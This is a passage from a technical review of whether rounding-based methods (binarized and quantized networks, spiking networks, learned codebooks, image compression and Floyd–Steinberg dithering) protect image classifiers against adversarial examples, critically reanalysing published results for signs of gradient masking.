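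They also found that with rounded pixels, the loss of accuracy stayed the same when the limit rose from 0.1 to 0.3. The half-bin inference cannot explain this, because 2-bit rounding would remove a change of 0.1 but not one of 0.3, so they must have run this attack differently. An accuracy loss that does not grow with the limit is again a sign of masked gradients. Bhattacharjee and Panda attribute the robustness of the chips themselves to gradient obfuscation.

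A separate comparison on CIFAR-100 included PGD. An ordinary network on the simulated chips was about 12% more robust than a conventional network with 4-bit pixels. But the test was easier for the chips, because the attacker computed the perturbations on a software copy of the network without the chips' imperfections.

Later papers repeat the robustness claim without stating the type of attack. Bhattacharjee and Panda do so even though they cite the journal version, whose abstract contains the warning about multi-step attacks. Panda (2020) is more cautious in *QUANOS*, which presents a method that gives each layer of a network its own precision. The paper credits two earlier works with showing that quantization provides security against a "certain level of adversarial perturbation", a phrase that specifies neither the level nor the attack. Panda had previously relied on FGSM alone, but also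 tested the new method with seven-step PGD at 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255.

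## Binary and low-precision activations as a defence, 2017 to 2026

When a defender rounds pixels, the perturbation limit caps the change that can reach the rounding step. This cap doesn't carry over to rounded activations, because the attacker's change first passes through at least one layer, which adds up the changes to many pixels. Suppose a unit in the first layer reads a patch of 3 by 3 colour pixels, or 27 values, with weights of +1 or −1. If each value moves by 8/255 (about 0.03) in the direction that raises the weighted sum, the sum rises by about 0.85.

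Rounding an activation, like rounding a pixel, erases a change that stays within one bin and turns a change that crosses a boundary into a full step. The next layer adds up these steps from many units. Rounding can therefore remove an error early in the network or make it grow from layer to layer.

### Binarized networks on handwritten digits

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, expected binary values to break up the nearly linear behaviour that FGSM exploits. They also suspected that networks that are hard to train with gradients would be hard to attack with gradients. Their MNIST networks had a full-precision first layer, followed by layers with binary weights and activations. One version multiplied the activations by a small learned scaling factor.

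The table shows accuracy under FGSM for networks with 256 filters in the first layer. In the last column, the attacker did not have the weights and made the examples on a small substitute network:

| MNIST | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.3, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 74% | 34% | 17% | 73% |
| Binarized | 89% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Binarized, with scaling factor | 73% | 37% | 16% | 54% |

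The plain binarized network looks the most robust when the attacker has its weights and the least robust when the attacker does not. Athalye and colleagues later listed this pattern as a sign of gradient masking. The scaling factor removed the whole advantage against the white-box attack even though the activations still took only two values, so the advantage must have come largely from the size of the numbers in the network.

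Galloway and colleagues gave a similar explanation. In their 64-filter network, binarization made the logits about four times as large. Large logits push the softmax probabilities towards 0 and 1, where the gradient of the loss almost vanishes. They suspected that the jumps in a binarized network also mask gradients, in a way that would be harder for an attacker to overcome.

They also tried choosing the binary weights of one layer at random each time the network ran. Under 100 iterations of a targeted Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version kept 71% accuracy, compared with at most 1.8% for full-precision networks. After 1,000 iterations it kept 38%. The network changed slightly at each step of the attack, which is the situation that expectation over transformation (EOT) addresses.

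Adversarial training with PGD gave a more dependable result. With 256 filters, the scaled binarized network then had 85.6% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3, compared with 85% for the full-precision network. With 64 filters, the binarized network had 67% accuracy, compared with 80% for the full-precision one.

### Rounded activations and learned thresholds

In *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2018), Rakin, Yi and colleagues kept full-precision weights and rounded only the activations. Their network first passes each activation through the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. It then rounds the result to evenly spaced levels, which for 2 bits are −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1. In a second version, adversarial training also adjusts the thresholds between the levels.

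They trained a ResNet-18 on PGD examples and attacked it on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255:

| Activations | Clean | FGSM | Seven-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 87.59% | 58.16% | 48.70% |
| 2 bits, fixed thresholds | 82.33% | 71.8% | 70.51% |
| 3 bits, learned thresholds | 84.17% | 74.51% | 75.01% |
| 2 bits, learned thresholds | 85.76% | 76.37% | 79.83% |
| 1 bit, learned thresholds | 83.16% | 76.09% | 77.62% |

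The best result, 79.83%, is slightly above the 79.16% reported for thermometer encoding before BPDA broke it. The defence also has the same weakness as thermometer encoding. With learned thresholds, one step of FGSM caused more errors than seven steps of PGD at every bit depth. Adversarial examples made on a separate VGG-16 network reduced the 2-bit network's accuracy to 60.46%, far below its accuracy under the white-box attack.

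Rakin and colleagues also tested zeroth-order optimization (ZOO), an attack that estimates gradients by changing the input slightly and observing the output. It succeeded on 81.75% of the images against the full-precision network and on none against the rounded networks. Rakin and colleagues counted this as evidence of robustness, but their explanation, that rounding prevented ZOO from estimating the gradient, describes gradient masking.

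Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, repeated the experiment with fixed 2-bit rounding. They added a network that rounds to 2 bits after ReLU6, a function that turns negative sums into 0 and caps the rest at 6. All three networks had PGD training, and the transferred examples came from a PGD-trained VGG-16:

| CIFAR-10 | Clean | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
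| Full precision | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| 2 bits after tanh | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| 2 bits after ReLU6 | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

The tanh version reproduced the high white-box accuracy, but it was less accurate than the full-precision network on transferred examples. The apparent gain disappeared with ReLU6. Lin and colleagues conclude that the tanh function masked the gradient and that rounding the activations slightly reduced robustness.

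### Error amplification and Defensive Quantization

To find out why rounding helps less inside a network than at its input, Lin and colleagues measured the distance between the first-layer activations of 128 clean CIFAR-10 images and those of their attacked copies, before and after rounding the activations to 3 bits. Rounding reduced the distance for small perturbations but increased it once the perturbation limit exceeded 3/255. In a VGG-16 network, the relative distance also grew with depth, and it grew faster with fewer bits.

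Their remedy limits how far each layer can stretch a difference. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs. The constants of successive layers multiply, so 28 layers that each stretch distances by up to 1.2 could together stretch them by a factor of up to 165. Defensive Quantization therefore adds a penalty to the training loss:

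loss = cross-entropy + (β/2) · Σₗ ‖WₗᵀWₗ − I‖²

Here Wₗ is the weight matrix of layer l, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When WₗᵀWₗ equals I, multiplying by Wₗ leaves all distances unchanged. The penalty does not control the rounding step, which has no finite Lipschitz constant because two almost equal activations on either side of a bin boundary can be rounded to values a full level apart.

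Lin and colleagues tested a Wide ResNet under FGSM at 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Bits per activation | Full precision | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rounding, clean | 94.8% | 94.7% | 93.9% | 92.8% | 84.9% | 42.0% |
| Ordinary rounding, FGSM | 39.3% | 30.2% | 19.0% | 14.1% | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| With penalty, clean | 95.9% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| With penalty, FGSM | 49.1% | 51.8% | 49.8% | 51.3% | 50.4% | 51.3% |

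Ordinary 5-bit rounding barely reduced clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack by nine points, so an engineer who checked only clean accuracy would miss the damage. With the penalty, rounding instead raised accuracy under attack, but by at most 2.7 points, whereas the penalty alone added 9.8 points.

The gains shrink under a multi-step attack. The next table uses 1-bit activations for Defensive Quantization. The PGD attack took ten steps, with the straight-through estimator supplying a gradient through the rounding:

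| CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 39% | 1% | 64% |
| Ordinary training, Defensive Quantization | 95.9% | 53% | 4% | 50% |
| PGD training | 86.6% | 46% | 44% | 83% |
| PGD training, Defensive Quantization | 87.5% | 53% | 50% | 86% |

Without adversarial training, Defensive Quantization offers almost no protection against PGD. The method added six points when combined with adversarial training, and seven points to a network trained on random-step FGSM examples. The PGD comparison doesn't include a network with the penalty but without rounding, so it can't separate their effects, though the FGSM results suggest that the penalty accounted for most of the improvement.

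In Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with ordinary training, their method reduced accuracy on transferred PGD examples from 64% to 50%, although they write that it consistently improves black-box robustness.

### How rescaling the logits broke binarized networks

Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, tested the explanation based on large logits. They trained some CIFAR-10 networks with only binary weights and others with binary weights and activations. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, these networks kept up to 78% accuracy, while comparable full-precision networks kept almost none.

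Two checks suggested gradient masking. More attack steps did not help, and adversarial examples transferred from a full-precision copy worked better than running PGD on the binarized network itself. Training these networks had already required a substitute gradient for the rounding step, but that gradient was not enough for the attack.

The chain rule shows the other obstacle:

slope for the pixels = (p − y) × J

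Here p is the list of class probabilities, y is a list with 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, and J, the Jacobian, contains the slope of every logit with respect to every pixel. If the network assigns a probability of 1 to the correct label, p equals y and the product is zero regardless of J.

Suppose a network has two classes and the correct logit exceeds the other by 200. The probability of the wrong class is then about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. The attacker can multiply both logits by 0.02 before the softmax, which reduces the gap to 4. The correct class then gets a probability of 98.2%, and p − y is no longer zero. Scaling doesn't change the order of the logits, so the network's predictions stay the same.

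The multiplier also must not be too small, because it scales J and the gradient vanishes as the multiplier approaches zero. Gupta and Ajanthan give two rules for choosing it. The first sets the average stretching factor of J to 1, then lowers the multiplier if necessary to keep the correct label's probability at or below 0.99. The second searches for the multiplier that makes each image's gradient most sensitive to small pixel changes.

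The first rule gave these accuracies:

| CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD | PGD, 20 restarts | PGD with rescaled logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% |

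Multiplying the logits by a single number removed nearly all the apparent robustness. Under FGSM, the fully binarized VGG-16 had 79.92% accuracy without this rescaling and 15.96% with it. Panda and colleagues had based their claim that binarized networks are intrinsically more robust on FGSM without rescaling.

The masking also depends on the network's design. For ImageNet, engineers usually keep the first and last layers at full precision and add scaling factors to the others. Gupta and Ajanthan found that ordinary FGSM and PGD succeeded completely against such networks.

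Adversarial training still worked with binary weights, but the resulting networks were less robust than the full-precision one. ResNet-18 networks trained on PGD examples, using three methods of binarizing the weights, kept 39% to 42% accuracy under the strongest attack, while the full-precision network kept 47%. Binary weights therefore lowered robustness by five to eight percentage points under attacks that allow for masked gradients.

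### Exact verification without gradients

Binary values also make it possible to replace an attack with a logical proof. For example, if a unit has five inputs and five weights, all +1 or −1, each product is +1 when an input matches its weight and −1 when it does not. The sum is therefore positive exactly when at least three inputs match, which is a statement about true and false values.

*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) translates an entire network into Boolean statements. A program called a SAT solver then looks for values that satisfy all of them. To test an image, the user adds the conditions that the change to the image stays within a set limit and that the network's label changes. Any solution is an adversarial example. If the solver proves that there is none, the image is safe from every attack within the limit.

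Such a proof covers one image at a time, and the search time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) continued this work. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2018) instead used the discrete structure to search for adversarial examples, but Gupta and Ajanthan note that its experiments covered only networks with a few layers on MNIST. Verification does not make a network more robust, so a binarized network can be easier to verify than a full-precision one and still be easy to fool.

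### Spiking networks

A spiking network also passes binary values between its units, but over a series of time steps. Each unit adds its incoming signals to a running total called the membrane potential. When the total reaches a threshold, the unit sends a 1, called a spike, and resets the total. Otherwise it sends a 0. In a leaky unit, the total also decays at every step.

With Poisson coding, the input is binary too. At each step a pixel produces a spike with a probability equal to its brightness, so a pixel of 0.6 produces about 60 spikes in 100 steps. This adds noise as well as rounding. The count typically varies by about 5 from one run to the next, while an attack of 8/255 shifts the expected count by about 3.

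Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020), in *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, credited such networks with robustness because of their discrete input and leaky units. Panda and Roy were among the co-authors. The table gives accuracy at 8/255 for an ordinary network followed by a spiking one trained with gradients:

| | White-box FGSM | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD |
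|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG5 | 10.4% / 15.0% | 1.8% / 3.8% | 9.3% / 16.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 28.9% / 31.3% | 1.9% / 4.9% | 41.5% / 46.5% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG11 | 17.1% / 15.5% | 8.5% / 6.3% | 15.6% / 16.5% |

Under white-box PGD, the spiking networks gained two or three points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and lost two on CIFAR-100. The evidence for robustness comes mainly from attacks transferred from ordinary networks. In those tests, reducing the time steps from 150 to 50 raised accuracy under FGSM by about five points, and increasing the leak added three to six points under FGSM and PGD.

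The effect of the number of time steps seems to depend on how the input is coded. *HIRE-SNN* (2021) examined spiking networks with direct coding, which receive the actual pixel values at every step. In these networks, using fewer steps lowered clean accuracy without significantly improving accuracy under attack.

As in BPDA, attackers replace the threshold's jump with a smooth curve on the backward pass and use the curve's slope, called a surrogate gradient. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attacking with the surrogate used in training can overstate robustness, and tries several surrogates until one succeeds. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) gives a similar warning about training methods that send errors back through random matrices, because standard attacks then get poor gradients.

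In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made the surrogate curve adapt during the attack. A narrow curve follows the jump closely but has almost no slope for units far from their threshold, while a wide curve gives every unit a slope at the expense of accuracy. Their attack tracks how far each unit's potential usually lies from the threshold and sets the curve's width roughly in proportion to that distance. They also wrote a version of PGD that adjusts its step size for each pixel.

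All the networks in this table had adversarial training. The attack columns give success rates on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so higher figures mean less robustness:

| Spiking network | Clean accuracy | Attack with the training surrogate | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky units, direct coding | 78.69% | 75.38% | 88.44% |
| Parallel spiking units, direct coding | 77.37% | 78.49% | 98.56% |
| Leaky units, Poisson coding | 71.81% | 59.55% | 63.60% |

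Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers have significantly overestimated the robustness of spiking networks. A weak attack can make these networks seem more robust than they are. For example, an earlier attack designed for spiking networks succeeded only 45% of the time against parallel spiking units, which have no fixed threshold or reset. In a separate comparison, every attack's success rate was still rising slightly after 1,000 steps, whereas earlier studies had often stopped at ten.

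Poisson coding held up better, even though Wang and colleagues used EOT to average over its randomness, but it lowered clean accuracy by about seven points. Their network ran for four time steps, so each pixel could produce only zero to four spikes, and the average for a mid-grey pixel typically varied by 0.25, eight times the perturbation limit. With that much noise, the remaining protection may come more from randomness than from rounding, though the experiment does not separate the two effects.

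Rounding is again most vulnerable for values near a boundary. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) identifies units whose potential is close to the threshold as a key limit on robustness, because a small change can make them spike or stop them from spiking.

### Quantized models in deployment

The evidence is mixed on whether quantizing a model (rounding its weights and activations so that it fits on a phone or another small device) makes it easier to fool.

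In *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, a study of language models on local hardware, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier research to argue that rounding errors in quantized models combine with an attacker's change and grow through the layers. They also warn that masked gradients make a quantized model look safer than it is, since an attacker can prepare the attack on a full-precision copy. Low precision also creates a hardware risk, because flipping one bit of a 4-bit weight in memory can reverse its sign or change its value by half.

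*On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024), from a Fraunhofer institute in Berlin, reports some benefit from quantization for image classifiers. It tested five standard attacks on networks whose weights and activations had the same bit width. Some attacks still succeeded at high rates, but they generally needed larger changes to the image than against full-precision networks.

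This result does not directly contradict the drop that Lin and colleagues measured, because they fixed the size of the change and counted errors. The change an attack finds is also only an upper limit on the smallest change that would fool the network. Masked gradients cannot explain the whole result, because one of the five attacks, the Boundary Attack, uses only the predicted labels. But gradient-free attacks can also overstate robustness. In Gupta and Ajanthan's tests, a fully binarized ResNet-18 kept 21.45% accuracy under the gradient-free Square Attack but only 0.03% under PGD with rescaled logits.

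## Learned codebooks, compression and dithering, 2022 to 2026

The defences described so far round single pixels or activations. Newer methods round whole patches of an image, using a codebook that a neural network learned from photographs. Image compression can also serve as a defence, because it rounds a condensed description of the picture. Dithering still rounds pixels, but it passes each pixel's rounding error to its neighbours.

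### Images as visual words

Vector quantization replaces a vector, or list of numbers, with the nearest vector in a codebook. To apply it to an image, an encoder network first turns each patch into a vector of, say, 256 numbers. The index of the codebook entry that replaces this vector is the patch's token, or visual word. A decoder network then rebuilds the image from the entries. Training adjusts both networks and the codebook until the rebuilt images resemble the originals.

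Suppose each vector has two numbers and the codebook contains (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3). The vector (1.8, 0.5) is 1.9 from the first entry and 2.3 from the second, so it becomes (0, 0). The vector (2.2, 0.5) becomes (4, 0). As with pixels, a small change to the vector affects the result only near a boundary between entries. But the perturbation limit applies to the pixels, and small changes to many pixels can move the encoder's output a long way.

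Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, added such tokens to vision transformers, which read an image as a sequence of patches. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. With 1,024 codebook entries, each token carries 10 bits, compared with 6,144 bits for the original patch. Mao and colleagues argued that small perturbations leave the tokens unchanged, and that a network with so little detail per patch has to rely on the shapes of objects.

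Tokens often lose text, human faces and small objects. In their main version, each token is therefore accompanied by 32 numbers computed from the patch's unrounded pixels. The table shows accuracy for their base-size network:

| Test images | No tokens | Tokens only | Tokens and pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.73% | 78.67% | 79.48% |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 67.34% | 66.52% | 68.05% |
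| ObjectNet (unusual backgrounds and viewpoints) | 28.71% | 30.27% | 30.55% |
| ImageNet-Rendition (art and cartoons) | 38.15% | 48.82% | 44.77% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 28.60% | 39.10% | 34.59% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (altered textures) | 10.39% | 22.19% | 19.38% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers often get wrong) | 16.92% | 14.77% | 17.20% |

The largest gains were on drawings, art and images with altered textures, where shape matters most. The gains seem to come from rounding, because adding unrounded features from a similar encoder gave no improvement. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions, the error score fell from 53.5 to 46.2 with tokens and pixels but rose to 55.2 with tokens alone.

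None of these images came from an attack on the network. The photographs in ImageNet-A are unmodified, though the set is sometimes described as natural adversarial examples. Mao, Jiang and colleagues ran no gradient-based attack. Their training code blocks the gradient at the encoder, so an attacker who reused it unchanged would get a gradient only through the unrounded pixels, or no gradient if the model took only tokens.

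Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), a different group, later tested the version with tokens and pixels in their paper *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*. Its accuracy under one step of FGSM was 45.76%, compared with 44.32% for a similar transformer without tokens. On DamageNet, a collection of adversarial examples made on other networks, accuracy was 44.91% with tokens and 45.24% without. The large gains on drawings did not carry over to either attack, and neither attack was designed for the codebook.

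### Training through the codebook

Mao, Chen and colleagues wanted better accuracy on ordinary and unusual images, and used a codebook to make training examples. Their program handles each training photograph in four steps:

1. Encode and decode the photograph x to get a reconstruction x̂.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss at x̂.
3. Add 0.1 times this gradient to x.
4. Encode and decode the result, and train the classifier on it.

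The third step uses the identity version of BPDA to skip the encoder, the codebook and the decoder in the backward pass. Computing the gradient through both networks would have more than tripled the memory and computation.

One step using this crude gradient still changed 3.8% of the visual words the codebook assigned, or about 30 of the 784 in a 224 by 224 pixel image. A step four times as large changed 13%. Attackers can also fool language models, which take discrete tokens as input from the start.

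The evidence that these changes are harmful is indirect, because Mao, Chen and colleagues measured how well the trained classifiers did and not how often the altered images fooled a classifier. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Training images | Clean | FGSM | DamageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.13% | 12.19% | 5.94% |
| Reconstructions | 76.38% | 23.94% | 9.12% |
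| 3.8% of words replaced at random | 76.47% | 29.01% | 10.70% |
| 3.8% of words changed by the gradient | 76.52% | 30.66% | 14.42% |
| 13% of words changed by the gradient | 74.28% | 36.20% | 17.76% |

Most of the improvement under FGSM comes from training on reconstructions and random replacements. Following the gradient added only 1.7 points under FGSM, but 3.7 points on DamageNet. Mao, Chen and colleagues also ran AutoAttack at limits of up to 1/255 and found some improvement.

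They normally remove the codebook after training. Leaving it in front of the ResNet-50 raised accuracy under FGSM from 30.66% to 55.40%, but accuracy on DamageNet rose only from 14.42% to 20.44%. They do not say how FGSM obtained a gradient through the codebook in this test, so masked gradients could explain much of the gain under FGSM.

### Compression and realistic detail

A learned compression model also has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder condenses the image into a set of numbers and rounds them to save space, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. A defender can compress and rebuild every image before classifying it, hoping that the lost details include the perturbation.

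In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested this defence on ImageNet with attacks designed for it. They distinguish a compression model's distortion, which is the distance between a reconstruction and its original, from its realism, which is how closely its reconstructions as a group resemble natural photographs. When compression loses the exact texture of a tree's leaves, a realistic model generates a plausible texture, while a model trained only for low distortion may leave a blur.

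They used six attacks, all based on PGD:

| Attack | Source of the gradient |
|---|---|
| Static | The classifier alone, ignoring the compression |
| White-box | The compression model and the classifier together |
| Identity BPDA | The classifier, at the reconstructed image |
| U-Net BPDA | A second network trained to imitate the compression |
| Distortion | The difference between the image and its reconstruction, which the attack tries to increase |
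| Adaptive realism | The same compression model at a different realism setting |

The next table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 at 8/255. HiFiC is a more realistic relative of Hyperprior, and CRDR has an adjustable realism setting:

| Compression | Clean | Static | Distortion | Identity BPDA | U-Net BPDA | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 60.76% | 64.75% | 10.01% | 0.24% | 5.19% |
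| ELIC | 60.03% | 57.59% | 51.63% | 27.24% | 4.98% | 9.01% |
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 27.16% | 78.67% | 3.18% | 0.02% | 78.72% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 56.84% | 55.37% | 32.19% | 7.98% | 6.65% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.14% | 36.96% | 33.58% | 12.12% | 8.60% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 57.36% | 49.35% | 50.77% | 26.64% | 23.92% |

The adaptive realism attack lowered the last figure for high-realism CRDR further, to 21.18%. Identity BPDA works very well against rounded pixels but was weaker against most of the learned models. It assumes that a reconstruction is close to its original, which is less true of models that invent detail.

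Hyperprior appeared almost perfectly robust to the white-box attack because of gradient masking. Räber and colleagues tested for this by replacing the gradient through Hyperprior with a random vector. After 400 steps at 8/255, accuracy was 79.18% with the real gradient and 78.74% with the random one, so the real gradient helped the attacker no more than noise did. The U-Net BPDA attack reduced accuracy to 0.02%.

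### How much realism helps

Under each model's strongest attack, the realistic versions kept more accuracy. At 4/255, the ResNet-50 had 11.83% accuracy with HiFiC and 0.98% with Hyperprior. With CRDR, it had 34.50% at high realism and 16.30% at low realism. With MRIC, another adjustable model, it had 39.00% and 26.68%, respectively.

Hyperprior and HiFiC may differ in more than realism. Hyperprior has high clean accuracy but low accuracy under the static attack, which suggests that it preserves more detail, including more of the perturbation. CRDR allows a fairer comparison because only its realism setting changes, although low realism also reduces its clean accuracy by about 16 points.

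Most of these attacks took only ten steps. Räber and colleagues also ran the white-box attack on CRDR for longer, using 5,000 photographs:

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 1.52% | 6.46% |

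High realism still helped under the longer attack. After 400 steps at 4/255, the classifier kept 31% of its clean accuracy, compared with 17% under low realism. But the ten-step figures greatly overstate the protection. At 8/255, high-realism CRDR lost nearly three quarters of its ten-step accuracy, and its accuracy was still falling slightly between 200 and 400 steps.

CRDR seems slightly better than an adversarially trained network under ten-step attacks at 4/255, with 35.88% accuracy compared with 33.20%, but CRDR's accuracy is only 19.22% after 400 steps.

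Räber and colleagues conclude that realism itself makes the attack harder, and that gradient masking does not explain the difference. They measured how unevenly the loss changes around an attacked image, and found that its standard deviation was 0.05 without compression, 0.33 with low-realism CRDR and 0.32 with high-realism CRDR. CRDR therefore probably masks gradients somewhat, but no more at high realism than at low.

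Repeated compression can mask gradients and so appear more robust than it is. The same group had earlier reported that several rounds of compression protect better than one. In the new study, 50 rounds of JPEG compression left 67.92% accuracy when the attacker computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but 7.10% when the attacker used the gradient of a single round against the same defence.

Realistic compression did not help classifiers that were already robust. When Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of eleven leading models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, accuracy under attack fell for every model at every perturbation limit tested. For the most robust model, it fell from 70.66% to 66.76% at a limit of 4/255. The researchers suggest that compression may remove details these models have learned to use.

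They left out compression based on diffusion models, which reconstructs images even more realistically, because attacking it takes too much computation. In a small test of a related defence that uses a diffusion model to clean images, attacking 64 photographs took two days on two powerful graphics processors. The defence ran in a weakened form to reduce the computation needed for the gradient, and the attack lowered accuracy to about 20% at 8/255.

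### Floyd–Steinberg dithering

Printers use dithering to suggest shades of grey with black dots on white paper. The Floyd–Steinberg method goes through an image row by row and rounds each pixel to the nearest of K levels. After rounding each pixel, it adds fractions of the rounding error to neighbouring pixels it has not yet reached: 7/16 to the right, 3/16 below and to the left, 5/16 directly below, and 1/16 below and to the right.

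With K = 3, the levels are 0, 127.5 and 255. Take a block of four grey pixels, each with a value of 90, and ignore the errors that leave the block:

| Pixel | Value with earlier errors added | Rounded value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 90.0 | 127.5 | −37.5 |
| Top right | 73.6 | 127.5 | −53.9 |
| Bottom left | 68.2 | 127.5 | −59.3 |
| Bottom right | 44.9 | 0 | +44.9 |

Ordinary rounding would turn all four pixels into 127.5. Dithering turns one of them black, so the average is 95.6, much closer to 90.

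If an attacker lowers every pixel to 87, the bottom left pixel reaches 63.4, just under the boundary at 63.75, and turns black. Its error raises the bottom right pixel to 94.0, which rounds to 127.5. The black dot has moved one place to the left, and the average is still 95.6.

Under ordinary rounding, a change of 3 could not have affected any of these pixels, because 90 is 26 units from the boundary. Dithering lacks this protection and instead scatters the effect of the perturbation. Blurring the result averages neighbouring dots and removes much of the scatter. However, dithering roughly preserves the brightness of larger areas, so a smooth perturbation can survive both steps.

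*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) tested dithering with 2 to 20 levels per colour channel as a way to protect large existing models without retraining them. Its main model was DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model whose output other programs use to classify images, outline objects, estimate depth and find similar images. Earlier work had used only two levels, on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, with a small network trained on dithered images.

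They ran three attacks for 50 steps with a limit of 3/255. One was PGD, and another, MI-FGSM, carries some of each step's direction over to the next. The third, the Structure Invariant Attack (SIA), averages gradients over copies of the image with randomly resized, rotated or otherwise altered blocks, so that the perturbation survives processing. None of the attacks in this table took the defence into account:

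| Classification with DINOv2 | Clean | PGD | MI-FGSM | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.89% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| Ordinary rounding, K = 3 | 85.85% | 80.08% | 77.72% | 65.66% |
| Dithering, K = 2 | 27.52% | 29.23% | 29.49% | 27.79% |
| Dithering, K = 3 | 91.74% | 87.81% | 85.19% | 75.23% |
| Dithering, K = 8 | 93.71% | 56.49% | 24.90% | 6.42% |
| Dithering, K = 20 | 94.89% | 7.86% | 0.52% | 0.66% |
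| Blur only | 90.83% | 88.60% | 86.24% | 69.72% |
| Dithering, K = 3, then blur | 90.83% | 88.99% | 88.07% | 79.55% |

Two levels destroy too much of the image, and 20 levels leave the perturbation almost intact. With three levels, dithering beats ordinary rounding in every column. But the blur provides most of the protection in the combined defence. Adding dithering to the blur gained less than two points under PGD and MI-FGSM, and about ten under SIA.

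Dithering also helped PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images. On open-ended questions, SIA reduced its accuracy from 77.1% to 32.7%. With three-level dithering, accuracy was 69.2% on clean images and 62.2% under attack.

### An attacker who expects dithering

Belousov and colleagues then gave the attacker knowledge of the dithering. At each step, the attack reduced the image to between 3 and 15 levels, either every time or with a probability of one half, and used identity BPDA for this step. They tried every combination and reported the lowest accuracy:

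| Classification under SIA | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Dithering, K = 3 | 75.23% | 69.33% |
| Dithering, K = 4 | 55.44% | 45.87% |
| Blur only | 69.72% | 67.37% |
| Dithering, K = 3, then blur | 79.55% | 77.33% |

They conclude that the combined defence holds up even in the worst case, but the informed attack was probably far from the strongest available. Their description of the attack does not include the blur. A blur is a weighted average with an exact gradient, so an attacker can treat it as one more layer of the network. PGD reduced the undefended model's accuracy to zero, yet the model with blur alone kept 87.68% accuracy under the informed version of PGD. An attack that accounted for the blur would probably lower that figure.

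Against three-level dithering with blur, the attack was weakest when it reduced the image to three levels at every step, although this setting should match the defence best. Accuracy was 89.91%, ten points higher than under the unaware attack. The attack was strongest when it used 12 levels half of the time. Even on the undefended model, rounding at every step could make the attack fail, raising accuracy from 0.39% to 91.61%. Belousov and colleagues say that constant rounding restricts the gradients too much. If so, the attack's search was failing, and the high accuracy is little evidence that the defence works.

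A more demanding test would run the actual dithering and blur in every forward pass. In the backward pass, it would use the blur's exact gradient and try several smooth substitutes for the dithering. It would also raise the perturbation limit above 3/255 to check that accuracy eventually falls to zero.
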